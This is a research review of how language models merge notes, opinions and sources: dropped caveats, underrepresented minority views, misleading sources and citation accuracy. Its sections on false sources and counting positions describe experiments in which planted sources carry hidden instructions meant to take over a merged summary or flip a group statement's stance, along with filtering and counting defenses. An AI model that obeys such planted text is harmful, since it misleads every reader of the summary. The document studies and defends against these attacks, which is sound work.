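Suppose a post on X claims that a blood pressure drug doesn't work, and two contributors write notes. Note A reads "In a 2019 trial, the drug lowered blood pressure in people over 60." Note B reads "The drug may lower blood pressure if patients also cut down on salt." A model could merge them into "The drug lowers blood pressure." That looks like the point on which the notes agree, but they agree on it only once both caveats are gone. The notes cover different patients:

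| | Cuts down on salt | Doesn't cut down on salt |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | Both notes | Note A |
| 60 or under | Note B | Neither note |

The two notes overlap only on older patients who cut down on salt, yet the merged sentence covers everyone, including younger patients neither contributor mentioned. It also drops the "may" from Note B and presents a 2019 result as a standing fact. If the model cites both notes, the sentence will look better supported than either original claim, although neither note supports it.

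A faithful version could read "The drug lowered blood pressure in people over 60 in a 2019 trial, and may do so in patients who also cut down on salt." That is 119 characters, while the short version is 31. Both fit within X's limit of 280, but the short one leaves more room for a third contributor's point, and raters may prefer it because it answers the post more directly. Guan's rule merges claims only when each entails the other, so it would keep these two claims separate.

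A caveat's position in its source may also matter a little. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries resemble the beginning of a source slightly more than the middle or the end, where authors often put their limitations. The difference is too small to explain much of why caveats are lost.

### Scope and time in summaries of research

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. The models wrote 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. Two experts then checked for three ways a summary can broaden a result: turning a finding about particular participants into a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", changing the past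 tense to the present, or turning the finding into a recommendation.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, only 20 contained a conclusion that was broad in any of these ways. Many more of the summaries did, and asking for accuracy usually made things worse:

| Model | Broad conclusions in 100 summaries, plain request | The same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
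| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models that received it. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, tentatively, that it may work like telling people not to think of a pink elephant. The instruction also didn't mention scope or tense, so a model could apply it only to names and numbers. That would explain why the instruction didn't reduce broad conclusions, but not why it increased them.

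For the full articles, they compared three GPT-4 and DeepSeek systems with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarize new research for other doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. Odds make the gap sound larger than it is. If 40 percent of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 76 percent of the models' would have. That is still a large difference, but it might have been smaller if the human summaries had come from press officers or journalists.

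A trial found that two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

The experts also counted milder changes, such as "did not result in" becoming "does not", which few readers would find misleading. Shifts to statements about whole categories, the most common kind, are more concerning. According to *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such statements differently, so a chatbot may summarize a finding in terms the researchers would consider too broad.

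### Certainty in medical and scientific text

Many of those broad conclusions still contained "may" or "suggests", so they are little evidence of whether models preserve doubt. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested this directly on 1,200 hospital documents. They marked 9,184 medical findings and the words that showed how sure the doctor was, then sorted the findings into five levels: definitely absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and something to check for. Three models then summarized each document for another clinician or rewrote it for the patient.

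The models left out about half of the findings or more. Of those they kept, fewer than half stayed at the original level, and roughly two in five became definite statements, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". A second, "guarded" prompt told the models to use only the source and not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones. The ranges below cover all three models:

| Findings that stayed in | Clinician summary, plain | Clinician summary, guarded | Patient version, plain | Patient version, guarded |
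|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same level of certainty | 43–46% | 56–63% | 34–39% | 43–48% |
| Became definite | 38–42% | 24–29% | 43–45% | 34–40% |

The guarded prompt helped every model on both tasks, which suggests that naming the problem works better than asking for accuracy in general terms. Summaries for patients fared worst with either prompt, and patients are the readers least able to notice a missing caveat.

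The two-in-five figure may be somewhat high, because a patient version can express doubt in new words, such as "the doctors aren't sure yet", which a search for standard clinical phrases could miss. The scores also cover more than hedged statements, since over a third of the marked findings were confident denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia".

A different method gives lower numbers for medicine. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model compare each original with its rewritten version, without knowing which was which, and judge which sounded more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Du and colleagues also tested, changed the certainty of only 3.4 percent of the sentences matched between full radiology reports and their rewritten versions. But most sentences in a report express no uncertainty. Models made uncertain sentences more certain 25 to 30 percent of the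 time. A fair estimate seems to be that, with a plain prompt, these models lose the hedge in between a quarter and two-fifths of hedged medical statements.

The models did worse with scientific findings. The five main models changed the certainty of 38 to 64 percent of single sentences that they only had to paraphrase, and 44 to 75 percent of those they rewrote as news. Journalists' versions of the same findings differed in certainty 24 percent of the time, although the journalists weren't following the same instructions. Larger models reduced the problem unevenly. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 percent of the sentences it rewrote as news, and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 70 percent.

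Belem and colleagues then had each model rewrite its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the radiology sentences more certain than the original after one rewrite, and 40 percent after five. Scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round. Merged text could well be rewritten repeatedly, since Grok revises its notes several times, and the plan to merge 1,000 opinions in stages would put each through three rewrites.

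### Caveats lost before the model starts

A summary can preserve every caveat in its source and still be overconfident if the source has already dropped some. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) covers about 14,000 articles from eight journals. A model rated the strength of the main claim in each article's abstract, discussion and conclusion on a scale from 1 to 10. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the social science and humanities journals, its strength differed little between sections.

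Publishers often charge for full articles, so a model may be able to read only the abstract. It could then repeat the abstract faithfully but sound surer than the authors do in their discussion. A contributor who writes a note from the abstract could do the same, and no check of the merged note against the contributors' notes would find the missing doubt. The evidence for this is indirect, because Thelwall measured how one model rated different sections, did not compare those ratings with people's, and did not test any summaries.

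### Summaries that become more cautious

Models sometimes add caveats or weaken claims instead. The real merged note on medical debt included a limit, "unilaterally", that no contributor had written. When GPT-5.4 rewrote scientific findings as news in Belem and colleagues' test, it made 15 percent of them more certain and 31 percent less certain. Llama 3.3 also weakened radiology findings more often than it strengthened them. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Tang and colleagues in which summaries of medical evidence sometimes overstated the results and sometimes made them less clear.

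Cases where a summary is more cautious than its source are usually the minority. In Du and colleagues' tests with the plain prompt, only 1 to 2 percent of the findings kept in the summaries became more doubtful. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, newer models given a plain request narrowed the conclusion in 2 to 5 percent of their summaries and broadened it in 14 to 71 percent.

A summary can also gain some kinds of hedges while losing others. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small model summarize the transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos. Formal hedges such as "probably" became more common, but conversational ones such as "I feel that" fell from about 4.6 to 0.9 per 100 words. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, and the summaries read more like textbook explanations. A second model, asked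 to spot misleading videos, missed 32 of 64 when it read the summaries and 1 when it read the full transcripts.

Wake and colleagues don't think a change in certainty alone explains that result, because emotional and personal language had disappeared as well. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to measure caution by counting hedges, since a "probably" attached to one claim doesn't make up for a "may" dropped from another.

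### What happens with several sources

All of these experiments gave the model one text at a time. They show that models lose caveats even without a second source to reconcile, but they can't show how much merging adds to this loss. The earlier study of document sets comes closest to measuring that, but it counted lost caveats together with other distortions.

People who review large numbers of studies already treat the loss of caveats as a serious risk. *ARISMA* (2026), guidelines for AI-assisted research reviews, names "epistemic drift" as the most distinctive danger of language models, warning that a polished summary can claim more than the original papers justify. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) sets stricter rules in a test that uses 102 articles. Its prompt forbids models to present a repeated but unsupported claim as fact, or to claim a consensus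 that the sources don't demonstrate. For each theme, the model must also list the sources that qualify or contradict the main claim, and the remaining uncertainty.

In that list, the model would have to enter the age limit from one blood pressure note and the salt condition from the other under the claim "the drug lowers blood pressure". A reader could then see at once that the merged sentence left out both.

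### Checking certainty and scope

Another approach is to ask a model specific questions about a finished summary. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 questions, six of them about certainty. One checks whether the summary omits words such as "may" or "suggests". Others check whether it exaggerates the scope of a finding, leaves out a condition that changes the meaning, or reports a planned event as past. The last question would catch "has banned" in place of "plans to ban".

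The model scores each question from 1 to 10, and a small program trained on human judgments turns the scores into a verdict. On news summaries in eight languages, the verdicts averaged 75 percent accuracy, compared with 50 for guessing and 72 for the best rival method. These figures are for faithfulness overall, so the questions could be better or worse at catching lost caveats.

Some evidence suggests that a separate check could work. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash a single finding and asked how certain the doctor was, it chose the right level 78 percent of the time. But it kept the right level in fewer than half of the findings it included in its plain summaries, so it can often recognize a caveat that it fails to preserve when summarizing.

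Checkers have to compare the summary with its source, since "the drug may help" is an error only if the source was more or less certain than that. They also have to allow for disagreement among people, since the 129 volunteers in Belem and colleagues' validation study often differed over which of two sentences sounded more certain. The study's judge model matched the average human opinion better than a typical volunteer did, so it is useful for comparing systems but less reliable for judging a single sentence.

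An average can also hide errors, because opposite errors cancel out in it but can still mislead someone who reads only one correction. Adding three instructions, the last of which was to preserve certainty, made models about as likely to weaken a scientific finding as to strengthen it. This nearly removed the bias, but about 40 percent of the sentences still differed in certainty from the original.

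Researchers could test the effect of merging itself by writing pairs of short notes that make the same claim, with either the same caveat in both notes or a different one in each. Equal numbers of caveats would concern certainty, scope, condition and time. Models and people would merge every pair, once within 280 characters and once with no limit, and would also rewrite each note alone. Annotators would record whether each caveat survived, changed or disappeared while its claim remained. If models lost more caveats from mismatched pairs than from matching ones, even with unlimited space, the cause would be the effort to make the sources agree. If the gap appeared only under the limit, X could reduce the loss by allowing longer notes.

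## What happens to disagreement, minority views and false sources

The two notes on the blood pressure drug could both be true because they covered different patients. Other notes contradict each other, and a model that merges them needs a rule for handling the conflict.

Suppose a post claims that a music festival drew 10,000 people, and five contributors write notes to correct it. Three write that it drew 1,000 people. Two write that it drew 2,000, and link to the organizers' ticket count. A model could merge the notes in at least four ways:

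| Rule | Merged sentence | Why it could count as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | The festival drew 1,000 people. | Three of the five notes support it |
| Average | The festival drew between 1,000 and 2,000 people. | Both figures fit the range, so every note supports it |
| Report both | Three notes put attendance at 1,000 and two put it at 2,000. | It credits each figure to the right notes |
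| Judge who is right | The festival drew 2,000 people, according to ticket sales. | The two notes with evidence support it |

The sources support every claim in these sentences, but they wouldn't support a literal average, because no contributor wrote 1,400. The sentences leave readers with different beliefs, and only the one with both figures shows that the contributors disagreed. Checking a summary against its sources can't show which rule the model should have followed.

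The right rule for handling disagreement depends on the summary's purpose. When figures conflict in a fact-check, at least one is wrong, so it makes sense to find out which. In a consultation, both sides can be describing their wishes correctly, so the main question is how much of the summary each side gets.

### Minority opinions in large consultations

The most detailed evidence comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset of 3,000 opinions on ten questions, from 300 Americans per question. Five questions had two clear sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how people would change tipping.

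Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions, and the researchers recruited 4,500 other people to evaluate them, six per summary. Each person first wrote an opinion on the same question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers used most of these evaluations to train a small judge model, which predicts how someone with a given opinion would score a summary. Its scores agreed only moderately with people's, with a correlation of about 0.48, but it did better than the general-purpose models they tried. The judge then scored summaries by 18 models:

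- GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini
- Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4
- Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- Grok 4
- DeepSeek-V3.1, with and without extended reasoning
- eight sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters

The models' overall scores were close, between 0.55 and 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then leveled off. Newer models have since overtaken all of these models.

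To see how minorities fared, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways. The first counted participants who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The second used software to convert each opinion into numbers representing its meaning, then pick out the tenth that were most unlike their neighbors. The software compared tariff opinions only with others on the same side, and AI opinions only with others on the same theme.

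The table shows how much lower the minority scored on representativeness. One point on the five-point scale that people used equals 0.125 on the judge's scale.

| Group | Question | Gap on the judge's scale | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who thought they were in a minority | Tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.6 |
| People who thought they were in a minority | AI in people's lives | about 0.02 | about 0.2 |
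| Opinions that software found unusual | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Opinions that software found unusual | AI in people's lives | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Opinions that software found unusual | All ten questions, 300 opinions each | 0.036 | 0.3 |
| Opinions chosen at random | All ten questions, 300 opinions each | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The gap is small but consistent, averaging between 0.031 and 0.040 across the ten questions for every model. The gap was near zero for random opinions, so group size cannot be the cause.

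However, the two definitions picked out mostly different people, with less than 10 percent overlap. One participant who felt in the minority wrote that it was too early to judge the tariffs, which was a common view. Another, whose opinion the software marked as unusual, used AI for help fermenting kombucha. A council usually takes "minority" to mean the smaller side in a dispute, and neither definition matches that. Because the software looked for unusual opinions *within* each side on tariffs, its results don't show whether the smaller side lost out.

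A summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably leave out kombucha. But if only one resident in the high street consultation mentioned wheelchair access, leaving that out could matter a great deal, and the software would treat it as equally unusual. Part of the gap may also come from the judge, which could miss a rare argument that a summary includes.

When GPT-5 mini and a Qwen3 model summarized the first 500 opinions and then all 1,000, an opinion's place in the list made no clear difference to how well the summary represented it. This test doesn't support the paper's introduction, which lists order bias among the findings. The result also differs from the earlier experiment, in which models took most of their citations from the first two documents. Perhaps a model can use opinions from a whole list and still favor the first items when it has to name a source.

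### Majority and minority weight in small groups

Minority views were better represented in the Habermas Machine experiments. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) also used software to represent each text as numbers, then placed every opinion and group statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement with the question. They then calculated which mix of majority and minority positions best matched the group statements.

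In these groups, the minority made up 29 percent of participants on average. The first group statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching that share. After participants criticized the winning statement and the machine revised it, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority is at +1 on the line and the minority at −1, the first statement is at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42 and the revised one is at 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, closer to the middle. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which leads the minority to criticize it, and the revision then moves toward the minority.

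Even so, participants moved toward the majority more often (in 29 to 32 percent of rounds) than toward the minority (20 to 26 percent). The majority may simply have had more persuasive arguments. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements were no more likely to shift toward the majority, so repeated exposure to one side probably doesn't explain the difference.

A statement's position on a line also can't show whether readers would notice the disagreement, because a bland compromise and a statement that sets out both sides could both land near the middle. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, identifies the same limitation in an experiment that merged the views of lawmakers from the same Swiss party. Every faction might recognize its concerns in the merged statement, while voters could not tell from it what the factions disagreed about. Gudiño-Rosero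 proposes that such statements give the party's recommendation and then list the points its representatives disagree on.

The machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority, as *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out. It uses rankings, which don't record how strongly people feel. If three of five participants slightly prefer one statement and the other two detest it, the three still win. The weights suggest that this did little harm in practice, perhaps because the vote could only choose among the model's candidate statements, which already had something for everyone.

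These results are compatible with the DeliberationBank gap because Tessler and colleagues measured the balance between two sides, whereas the DeliberationBank researchers mostly measured whether a summary covered unusual opinions. Group size matters too. The Habermas Machine's participants wrote 65 words each on average, and in the comparison with human mediators its statements averaged 126 words, or about 25 per person in a group of five. For 1,000 people, a statement of that length would have about one word for every eight people. Participants in the small groups could also object to the first draft, and the minority gained most of its extra weight at that stage.

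### Filtering out false sources

A merged summary can represent everyone fairly and still be wrong. Tessler and colleagues warn that the Habermas Machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. When a model merges fact-checks, people may also write sources specifically to mislead it.

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, explain why merging makes this worse. A misleading page in a list of search results takes up only one entry. In a merged summary, the same page can change the whole answer, especially if it contains hidden instructions for the model. Their system tries to filter out such pages without knowing the right answer in advance:

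1. It splits the sources at random into two groups. A model drafts a summary of each group and breaks the draft into short claims.
2. For each claim, the model records whether each source supports it, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
3. The system scores each source by comparing its stances with those of the other sources. It uses only claims from the group that the source is *not* in, so that authors can't influence the claims used to judge them.
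4. It discards sources that score below a cutoff, and the model writes a new summary from the rest.

Simply counting agreement would not work in the third step, because sources that reject every claim agree with each other perfectly. The system therefore subtracts the agreement that would occur even between stances on unrelated claims:

score for a pair = matching stances on the same claim − matching stances on different claims

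Both terms are shares, and a source's final score is its average over all the other sources. Suppose half the claims on a long list are true, and every source takes a stance on all of them. The pairs then score as follows:

| Pair of sources | Match on the same claim | Match on different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Both reject every claim | 100% | 100% | 0 |
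| One accurate, one rejects every claim | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One accurate, one wrong about every claim | 0% | 50% | −0.5 |
| Both wrong about every claim | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Agreement between two sources is informative when their judgments depend on the claim. Two accurate sources accept and reject the same claims, which is unlikely to happen by chance. But two sources that reject everything would agree whatever the claims were, so their agreement is uninformative.

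Jiang and colleagues prove that authors maximize their expected score by checking the facts and reporting them honestly, if the sources err independently and are informative on average. Authors who want a place in the summary would then have a reason to be accurate.

They tested the system on about 2,400 questions. For each question, a model wrote five accurate sources, one of them very brief, and two false ones. One of the false sources also contained instructions meant to take over the summary. The table shows the percentage of summaries that answered correctly on two sets of questions:

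| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary with an instruction to follow the majority | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Summary of claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Summary after filtering the sources | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The gain is large, but the experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, and a stronger one would probably follow the hidden instructions less often. In another test, four of the seven sources contradicted every claim. A scoring rule based on simple majorities ranked those four highest, and 9.5 percent of the resulting summaries were correct, compared with 74.2 percent under the system's own rule.

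Filtering was harder on real web pages. On 43 questions with conflicting pages, it raised accuracy from 46.3 to 65.9 percent. But the deceptive source scored 0.047 on average and the lowest-scoring truthful one scored 0.049, too close for any cutoff to separate them reliably.

Short sources are also at a disadvantage. In the main tests, the brief but accurate source had average scores of 0.039 and 0.053, below the cutoff of 0.06, presumably because it addressed fewer claims. X could lower the cutoff for Community Notes, which are all brief, but three notes of a sentence or two might not contain enough claims to produce a reliable score.

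The system's main weakness is that it measures only whether sources' stances match, so two sources with the same false story score as well as two accurate ones (see the last row of the table of pairs). Jiang and colleagues concede that if ten sources make a claim and one contradicts it, their method has no basis for favoring the one. It also could not use the fact that two of the festival notes linked to a ticket count. The researchers suggest giving more weight to sources with a good record, which would bring in outside evidence but also require someone to decide whose record is good.

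A source can add a point that no other source makes, because the system treats the others as not addressing it. But a source that is right when most others are wrong may score below the cutoff. The summary then leaves out everything that source contributed, and readers never learn that anyone disagreed.

### Copied claims

When several sources copy the same mistake, they can outnumber the accurate ones. Suppose five websites copy a false article, while three accurate sources do their own research. With the pair scores above, each copy matches the other four copies and conflicts with the three accurate sources, so its average is (4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5) / 7 = 0.07. Each accurate source matches the other two and conflicts with all five copies, so its average is −0.21. With a cutoff of 0.06, the system would keep all five copies and discard all three accurate sources.

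If the system counted the five copies as one source, the accurate sources would average 0.17 and the false one −0.5. The filter would then work as intended.

Copied claims shouldn't count separately because they add no new evidence. Suppose a yes-or-no question has two answers that start out equally likely, and each source is right 70 percent of the time. If three sources agree after investigating separately, the chance that they are right is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93 percent. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 70 percent. People treat related sources as independent and become too confident in what those sources repeat. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, list this error, known as *correlation neglect*, among the obstacles to good public debate.

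Jiang and colleagues recommend removing near-duplicates before scoring. That would catch copied text, but not three contributors who each describe the same mistaken news article in their own words. For Community Notes, it might be better to count the separate pages the notes link to, and then check whether those pages rely on the same original report.

In a consultation, identical letters still count as support. If 50 residents send the same template letter, a summary should give its argument once and report that 50 residents sent it.

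### Counting positions before writing

Models can't reliably do this counting as they write. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis on *augmented democracy*, the idea that software agents could help citizens take part in more decisions, includes an experiment using opinions on yes-or-no policy questions from the Habermas Machine research. The experiment replaced one opinion in each group with text designed to control the group statement, then checked whether the statement changed its stance between agreement, disagreement and ambiguity.

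Statements that had been ambiguous, often because the group was evenly split, were the easiest to sway. When the planted text argued for the policy, 79 percent of the ambiguous statements switched to agreement, compared with 58 percent of those that had opposed the policy.

Gudiño-Rosero then added three defenses to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defenses in use | Statements with the wrong stance |
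|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model removes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| The same, and software reduces each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| The same, and training makes the model count the stances and apply a majority rule before writing | 20.2% |

The second model caught 99.3 percent of the attacks and removed no genuine opinions, yet nearly half of the statements still had the wrong stance. The attacks can't explain most of those errors. More likely, the small model was bad at working out the majority from the remaining opinions, which would also explain why training it to count helped so much. A model with a calculator for the tally, but without that training, got the stance wrong in 29.6 percent of statements.

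The full system also changed the stance of about 15 percent of statements when there was no attack. Some of these changes may have been corrections, since the original model was unreliable at counting. But reducing opinions to stances can lose detail. The view of a resident who wants the street closed only at weekends might be recorded as "agree". The model that lists the reasons could also invent one.

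Counting how many people hold each view makes a summary follow the majority more reliably, but it doesn't protect the minority. If three people support a policy and two oppose it, a majority rule produces a statement in favor. The software could serve the minority better by printing the tally beside the statement, as "three for, two against", so that readers know about the disagreement however the model words the statement.

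### Whether the model or the format loses minority views

Some of the evidence suggests that the gap comes from the single-text format. In DeliberationBank, the gap was nearly the same for all 18 models, which ranged from a tiny Qwen3 to GPT-5. If a lack of skill caused it, the strongest models should have had a much smaller gap. Outside raters also found no clear difference between the Habermas Machine and human mediators in whether their statements included the minority view.

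But the models could share a fault. Enríquez and colleagues note that minority views are often scarce in training text, which would affect every model. The same judge scored all 18, so any trouble it had with unusual opinions would affect every score. The human mediators were members of the public writing for groups of about five, so their results are weak evidence of how a professional would summarize 1,000 opinions.

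Settling the question requires comparing model summaries with human ones, and DeliberationBank contains no human-written summaries. People and models would need to summarize the same opinions at several fixed lengths, and also write a set of separate statements of the same total length. The minority would make up a known share of each set of opinions, such as 5, 20 or 40 percent. Its view would be expressed in ordinary terms in half the sets of opinions and in unusual terms in the other half. People who hold each view, rather than a judge model, would then rate how well each text represented them.

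| Result | Most likely cause of the loss |
|---|---|
| Models represent minorities worse than people do at the same length | The models |
| People and models do equally badly, but both improve with more words | Lack of space |
| Both do badly at every length, but separate statements fix the problem | The single-text format |
| Only views in unusual terms do badly, and only in the models' summaries | The models' handling of unfamiliar wording |

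The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a loss. A view that 5 percent of people hold doesn't need half the text, and those people may rate a summary low even if it treats them fairly. Boehmer and colleagues' rule of giving each view words in proportion to its number of supporters would be a reasonable starting point. It would need an exception for an objection that matters even if only one person raises it, such as the one about wheelchair access.

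## How accurate citations are and whether machines can check them

A summary that reports both sides of a dispute is useful only if it credits each position to the right people. Guan tested whether summaries do this, using 245 news stories whose sources gave diverse and sometimes conflicting facts. CAMS, the system that builds summaries from claims, reported both sides of 61 percent of the conflicts and credited the sides to the right sources 73 percent of the time. The older method of choosing passages before writing reported both sides of 22 percent of the conflicts and credited them correctly 55 percent of the time.

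Two people read all 245 stories to produce those figures. A site that publishes merged notes all day would need software to do most of that work.

### How a checker works

Most automatic checkers follow the same four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into claims.
2. Software finds the text that each claim cites.
3. A model judges whether that text supports the claim.
4. Software combines the verdicts into a score, or rejects the summary if any claim fails.

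Splitting an answer into separate statements loses very little of its content. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a doctor compared 330 statements that GPT-4 had extracted with the 72 answers they came from. All 330 were in the answers, and GPT-4 had missed only six others. The size of the statements matters more. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a news story about a man who died in Swansea. Tests had confirmed that he had measles but not that it killed him, and an inquest was due to open the following Tuesday. A model's summary called him "a man who died of measles" and reported that the inquest had already opened.

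When a model split that summary into five claims, only one passed, for a score of 20 percent. Cattan and colleagues split the same summary further, into questions and answers such as "Who died? A man" and "How did someone die? From measles". Seven of those 12 pairs passed, for a score of 58 percent. Smaller pieces show exactly where the error lies, but they also make the summary look better, because the harmless details around each error are counted separately. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows what unit the checker used.

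Matching citations to the claims they support can also be difficult. Zhang and colleagues had 14 models answer clinical questions with exact quotations, and counted a citation only toward the claim sentence just before it. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, so half of its claims counted as uncited, though some may have had good evidence a few lines further down.

In the third step, the judge can be a small classifier trained to recognize support, or a general model with written instructions. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash and gave it only the question, one claim and that claim's quotations. It judged each claim three times, and they used the majority verdict.

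### Citation recall and citation precision

The standard measures come from ALCE, a test that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built for models that answer questions from 100-word passages. ALCE treats each sentence as one claim, and a trained classifier judges support:

citation recall = sentences that their cited sources, read together, fully support / all sentences

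citation precision = citations that contribute to that support / all citations

Suppose a post claims that a town is shutting its library for good, and four contributors write notes:

- Date note: "The library will close for repairs on June 1."
- Length note: "The library repairs will take eight weeks."
- Vote note: "The council voted 6 to 3 to pay for the repairs."
- Jobs note: "No library staff will lose their jobs."

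A model merges them into three sentences with five citations:

| Sentence in the merged note | Notes it cites | Do those notes support it together? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted 6 to 3 to pay for the repairs. | Vote | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The library will close on June 1 for eight weeks of repairs. | Date, length | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| No staff will lose their jobs. | Length, vote | No | 0 of 2 |

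Recall is 2/3, or 67 percent, and precision is 3/5, or 60 percent.

A citation can count toward precision only if its sentence passes the recall test. Even then, ALCE marks the citation as irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other citations support the sentence just as well. The date note by itself doesn't support the sentence about the closure, because it doesn't mention eight weeks. But no other citation supports the June 1 date, so the citation to the note counts.

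If the sentence about the vote also cited the length note, that citation would be irrelevant and precision would fall to 3/6. Citing two notes that both report the vote would not lower precision, since either one supports the sentence alone. Gao and colleagues deliberately allow this repetition because people often cite several sources for an important claim.

The rule is too harsh on partial support. If a fifth contributor wrote "The library will close on June 1 for eight weeks of repairs," and the sentence about the closure cited both that note and the date note, ALCE would mark the date note as irrelevant, although it confirms the date. Human graders gave credit for partial support, and their precision scores were usually a point or two higher than ALCE's.

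Neither measure covers omissions. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top passage and citing it gets almost perfect citation scores. A model could likewise copy the vote note, ignore the other three contributors and score 100 percent on both measures.

### Pooling the sources or testing them one at a time

The sentence about jobs is true to the jobs note but cites two others, which makes it a misattribution. Whether a checker notices depends on which notes it reads:

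| What the checker compares each sentence with | Vote sentence | Closure sentence | Jobs sentence | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four notes pooled | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3/3 |
| Each cited note separately | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1/3 |
| Its cited notes together | Pass | Pass | Fail | 2/3 |
| Each of the four notes separately | Pass | Fail | Pass | 2/3 |

A checker that compares each sentence with all the notes at once misses the misattribution, because the jobs note is among them. Checking against one note at a time wrongly rejects the sentence about the closure, which needs two notes to support it.

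In the last row of the table, the total is right only because two wrong verdicts cancel out. Wu and colleagues check medical answers this way. Their system, SourceCheckup, tests every statement against every source in the answer and passes the statement if any single source supports it. They chose this method because some models put a footnote after each statement while others listed their links at the end of a paragraph, which made it hard to match sources to statements. The choice is reasonable for that purpose, but SourceCheckup's error rates could be too high because of joint support or too low because of misattribution.

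A pooled check is still useful alongside a check of the cited notes. If a sentence fails both, the model has probably added something. If it fails only the check of its own citations, the claim has a source and the system should correct the citation.

### Measured error rates

According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a citation raises three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

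Chatbots that supply their own references still sometimes cite papers that don't exist. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49 percent of the model's citations matched the record in PubMed, a database of medical papers, in every detail. This count is strict, because a small typing error counted as much as a badly wrong reference. But nobody checked whether the papers supported the claims, so the study treats 49 percent as an upper limit on how many citations were reliable. Nonexistent sources are easier to catch when a model merges claims from notes it was given, because software can compare each citation with the list of notes.

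The early measurements of how well citations support a model's sentences come from models that are long out of date. In Gao and colleagues' 2023 tests, the passages that ChatGPT cited fully supported 74 percent of its sentences on factual questions and 51 percent on "explain it like I'm five" questions from Reddit. GPT-4 did no better when given the same number of passages, at 69 and 44 percent.

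Wu and colleagues put 1,200 medical questions to five systems in January 2024. Depending on the system, between about 50 and 90 percent of answers contained at least one statement that none of their sources supported. Models without web access often invented links, and only 40 to 70 percent of the links they gave worked. GPT-4 with web search did best, but about 30 percent of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

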